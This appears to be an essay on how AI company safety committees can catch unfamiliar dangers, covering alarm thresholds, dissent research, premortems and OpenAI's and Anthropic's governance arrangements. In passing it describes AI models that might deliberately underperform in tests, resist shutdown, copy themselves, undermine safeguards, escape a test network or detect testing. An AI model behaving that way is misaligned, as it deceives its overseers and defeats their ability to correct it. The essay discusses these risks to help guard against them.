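A 30% false alarm rate would be intolerable if every alarm cancelled a product. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 releases, 20 of which are dangerous. In the original committee of seven equally perceptive members, the one-member rule would catch about 16 of the 20 and stop nearly 300 safe releases. The majority rule would probably catch one or none, and would stop hardly any safe releases. Compared with the majority rule, the one-member rule would stop about 20 more safe releases for each additional dangerous release it caught.

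Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens after a member raises a concern. Preventing a moderate harm might not justify cancelling 20 products, but it would justify 20 afternoons of extra checking. Suppose any member can order an investigation that confirms 90% of real dangers and clears 90% of safe models. The committee would then catch 71% of dangers and wrongly stop 3% of safe releases. Both figures are better than under a rule that two members must agree. This works only if the investigators can recognise the danger once somebody has pointed to it.

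OpenAI's 30-minute rule for highest-priority monitoring alerts works similarly, because staff should pause the activity unless they can clear the alert. OpenAI says it limits the cost of watching everything by using simple detectors to check a model's internal activity at every token. These detectors pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators, and only the most serious alerts page a person.

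The human committee has no equivalent, because OpenAI's leaders can act without the Safety Advisory Group. This is defensible, since one stubborn member could otherwise hold up every release. A company could prevent such deadlock by giving members a short automatic pause instead of a veto. For example, one member's written objection could delay a release for three days, after which the chief executive could overrule it only by giving reasons to the board's safety committee.

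OpenAI's rules sometimes put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. OpenAI wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as crossing a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. But this helps only with dangers that already have a threshold.

### Can a company appoint a dissenter?

A company that can't find a worried expert might ask a committee member to play devil's advocate, arguing against a proposal whatever they privately think. The Catholic Church had a devil's advocate from 1587 to 1983 to argue against candidates for sainthood. An appointed critic seems to be better than none. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 1990 meta-analysis by Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not.

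Someone who actually disagrees seems to be better still. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth described two experiments on this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, four people sat behind partitions and used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should get. All four favoured a low figure. The researchers had written in advance the messages that participants thought came from each other. Some participants read arguments from a person who seemed to want a much higher figure, while others read the same arguments from someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate.

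Participants who faced a sincere dissenter thought about both sides of the case, while those who faced the devil's advocate thought of more reasons to support their original view. This is a danger for a review committee, because members who have just heard an official counterargument may feel that they have dealt with the objections.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tried to make the devil's advocate more convincing. Groups discussed a management problem, again with a scripted critic, and the researchers varied whether people knew the critic's real opinion. Knowing that the devil's advocate believed the argument made no difference. People came up with more and better solutions only when the critic had not been asked to play a role.

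Nemeth's explanation is that people respond differently to someone who takes a risk by disagreeing, and that nobody can change the mind of a person who is playing a part. However, the second experiment counted people's ideas for solving a management problem, not the dangers they found in test results. The participants also had no launch date or promotion at stake. A sincere dissenter on a real committee might annoy colleagues so much that they stop listening.

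Studies of face-to-face groups had similar results. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop the groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups to choose between four job candidates, with the facts about the best one scattered among the members. Groups whose members all began by preferring the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began by disagreeing did better, even when nobody had started with the right answer.

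A false alarm may have some value. If a security researcher wrongly insists that a model has escaped its test environment, other committee members may check the logs more carefully and find a different problem. But they will probably be less willing to do this after many false alarms.

Ellerman (2025), in *Devil's Advocacy Within Organisations*, argues for making opposition a permanent part of an organisation, as courts and parliaments do. Courts are a counterexample to Nemeth's pessimism about assigned roles. A defence lawyer may privately think a client is guilty and still find the flaw in the prosecution's case, because the lawyer has time, access to the evidence and a career that depends on doing this well. Someone told to argue against a release two days beforehand has none of these. If a company appoints a critic, it should probably make criticism the person's main job.

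An AI company could also choose people who already disagree with it. When the Church considered making Mother Teresa a saint, it no longer had an official devil's advocate, so it invited Christopher Hitchens, a journalist who had called her a fraud. It listened to him and decided that his argument was irrelevant. An AI company could invite a critic too, but it would have to trust that person with confidential test results. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* suggests training groups to follow ground rules that make disagreement acceptable, which may be easier than finding a new critic for every release.

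### Imagining the disaster in advance

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised another technique, the premortem, in 2007. Before carrying out a plan, a team imagines that the plan has already failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and then the team members take turns reading their reasons out. Because everybody has the job of finding problems, nobody looks disloyal for naming one.

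The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had definitely happened than when it was only a possibility. The experiment didn't test whether the reasons were correct, though popular accounts often cite it as showing that premortems make people 30% better at identifying the causes of failure. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, students who held a premortem on a university's flu plan lost more confidence in it than students who criticised it in other ways, which is useful only if the plan is bad.

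A premortem still seems worth trying on a review committee because it takes less than an hour. It also uses an open question, and the research on managers suggested that people notice more kinds of problems when encouraged to look for more. The chair might ask members to imagine that the model they approved has killed thousands of people, and to write down how it happened. A committee of lawyers might still describe only lawsuits, so the technique can't replace a varied membership. Somebody also has to follow up on the answers.

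When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risks, its governance framework requires a written justification that includes foreseeable conditions under which the justification might stop being true. A premortem could supply those conditions. For instance, a committee might write that the justification would no longer hold if the model could tell when it is being tested, and a later test could then show that it can.

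### Designs for AI companies

In 2023, before most of the committees in this account existed in their present form, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier set out options for an AI ethics board's duties, legal structure, members, decisions and resources. They discussed how each might affect the board's ability to reduce risk, including the risk of unlikely disasters, but did not recommend a single design.

"How to Design an AI Ethics Board" found that most of the boards it examined had between 10 and 20 members. It says most boards will probably need technical, ethical and legal expertise, and argues that diverse perspectives make a board more likely to identify unprecedented risks. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. The paper also warns about part-time boards. Axon's ethics board had only two official meetings a year, and Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting. Two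 meetings a year may be enough to comment on a policy, but not to study a model's behaviour.

Their discussion of voting is directly relevant to the alarm rule. They pointed out that a board may become biased towards doing nothing if it requires too large a majority or too many members to be present. They also mentioned quadratic voting, which lets members show how strongly they feel. Each member gets a budget of credits, and casting several votes uses the square of that number, so one vote takes one credit and seven take 49. A specialist with 50 credits could outvote six mildly unconcerned colleagues who spend one credit each, but would then have only one credit left for the rest of the year. This discourages frivolous alarms, but it could leave the specialist almost powerless if a second dangerous model arrives in the same month.

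Schuett also suggested that AI companies adopt the "three lines of defence", a way of dividing responsibility common in banks. The people who build and sell the product manage its day-to-day risks. Risk and compliance specialists advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors, who report to the board of directors instead of management, check whether the other two groups are doing their jobs. In a related paper, Schuett argued that developers of advanced AI need an internal audit team because risk management can seem sound and still fail in practice.

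Companies and lawmakers have since adopted parts of these ideas, though not necessarily because of Schuett's work.

| Proposal or option | What exists now |
|---|---|
| A board chooses its own new members | Anthropic's trustees choose their successors; OpenAI's leadership appoints its Safety Advisory Group |
| Nobody loses a seat because of a decision they made | OpenAI's leadership can choose not to reappoint an adviser after a one-year term |
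| A contract makes the board's decisions binding | The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has a contractual right to approve safety and security actions |
| The board can meet quickly in an emergency | OpenAI's advisers have a fast track for urgent risks |
| Employees can report concerns to somebody independent | California requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel |
| Separate people manage risks, challenge the managers and check the whole system | The European code asks companies to assign similar responsibilities |

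None of these arrangements is known to let a single worried reviewer force an investigation. Schuett and colleagues expected companies to resist boards with binding authority because such boards would reduce the companies' power. The safety committee gained its right of approval only after two attorneys general became involved.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety documents that would ideally amount to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. If a company can't make the case, the training shouldn't continue, so an alarmed reviewer would only have to find a gap in the argument rather than prove that the model is dangerous.

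OpenAI called this an aspiration and admitted that AI models are hard to analyse with the same rigour, because new complexity appears as they become more capable. A safety case could also persuade people by its length. Kent's advice about colliders, to assign someone to look for flaws, would apply here too.

### Who looks after a danger that nobody tracks?

A committee usually reviews evidence about a list of dangers. If a danger isn't on the list, no team has to test for it and nobody gets into trouble for ignoring it. A company can try to fix this by making somebody responsible for dangers that aren't on the list.

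OpenAI's 2025 rules partly address unfamiliar risks by listing five research categories, which cover abilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the company's criteria for close tracking. These are a model's abilities to work independently for long periods, deliberately do badly in tests, copy itself and resist shutdown, undermine safeguards, and help with nuclear or radiological weapons. For each, OpenAI promised to work out in more detail how harm could occur, work on better tests and publish summaries where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group gets the results of periodic reviews and decides whether to recommend changes.

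Some categories already have planned responses. If a model might be hiding its abilities in tests, OpenAI would find a way around the problem or assume that the model is as capable as a cautious estimate allows. If a model has a dangerous level of ability in an area such as hacking, its safeguards must also withstand any ability it has to undermine them. These rules are sensible because reviewers don't have to wait for a perfect test. But the framework does not name a person responsible for each category or set a deadline for research to lead to a decision, and all five categories cover dangers that have already been identified.

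OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, went further by including a process for identifying unknown kinds of catastrophic risk. It also had the Preparedness team forecast risks and report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 version relies on a general assessment of risks instead of a separate search for unknown ones. It also puts less emphasis on safety drills and more on continuous attempts by testers to break the safeguards. Such testing may find more technical faults, but a drill can show whether people know whom to call when something strange happens. Not knowing whom to call was a problem before the Hugging Face break-in.

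Companies drop some dangers from their list of tracked risks because another department handles them. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company moved persuasion to its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Somebody was therefore still responsible for much of that risk, whereas no department is responsible for a risk that nobody has named.

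Dividing responsibility by subject, as OpenAI now does for biology and hacking, makes it clear whom to ask about each one. Dividing it by stage has a similar advantage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, arranges safeguards by whether a model is in research, in use inside the company or available to the public. A danger can still fall between two subjects or two stages. One person or small team could have the job of looking for these gaps, with the right to see raw results, question any other team and order one extra investigation for each major release. OpenAI had an opportunity to create such a role when it rewrote its framework.

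Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, set up to look for weaknesses in the company's own safety work, does some of this. It reviewed a 2025 report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company. The team was checking its own employer's report, but having to satisfy a named group of sceptics is a better safeguard than relying on a busy committee member to read the appendix.

Such people are hard to evaluate, because a year without discoveries could mean that there was nothing to find or that they looked in the wrong places. A company could occasionally plant a strange result in the test data and see whether they report it, as long as it tells them the result is fake before anyone acts on it.

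### What the rules would cost

False alarms take time to investigate. A committee that reviews 50 safe releases a year would face about 15 false alarms under the one-member rule in the original example. If each took three working days to resolve, the company would spend 45 working days a year on them. Requiring two members to be worried would reduce this to about seven days, but the committee would catch little more than half as many dangers. Limiting each member to a few alarms a year would also save time, but members who reached their limit couldn't raise an alarm about a danger they noticed later that year.

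Structured disagreement is slow too, though how slow depends on the method. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which someone presents a rival plan as well as criticising the original.

A pause can also delay safety work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted stricter security rules, which it said caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A significant number of jobs were still on hold in mid-August 2026. The company moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, but researchers who needed a powerful model to test a safeguard may still have had to wait.

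If a committee delays a release, competitors may not wait. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. A committee that flags risks very readily could therefore make its own company safer while customers move to a competitor whose committee flags none.

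A company can also easily weaken the specialist's seat without abolishing it. In the earlier example, the committee with one specialist caught 85% of dangers under the one-member rule. If the company chose a more agreeable specialist with only a 20% chance of raising the alarm, that would fall to 41%, but the committee's list of job titles would not change. To prevent this, outside directors, rather than the people whose products the specialist reviews, could make the appointment, and the term could be long enough that the specialist isn't replaced after one unpopular decision. A second specialist would also help, provided they aren't just a friend the first one recommended.

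A specialist can also rely too heavily on one theory. Someone who has spent ten years studying deceptive models may see deception everywhere and give little attention to a new way of making a virus. Rotating specialists from different fields would reduce this problem, but each new member would need time to learn how the company works and earn the others' trust.

People affected by common harms are the most likely to lose out. If the committee spends a meeting on a strange log, it may not get to the hiring tool that rejects older applicants. Replacing a privacy lawyer with an alignment researcher makes this worse, so a company should generally add the researcher and keep the lawyer. Schuett and colleagues also warned that other teams may check risks less carefully if they think a board is doing it for them.

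A company could use a majority vote for familiar harms, which most members can recognise, and let any one member order an investigation of an unfamiliar one. But someone would first have to decide whether a risk was familiar or unfamiliar. If a model's attempt to leave its test network was recorded as a routine security fault, the only member who understood it would still need a majority vote to have it investigated.
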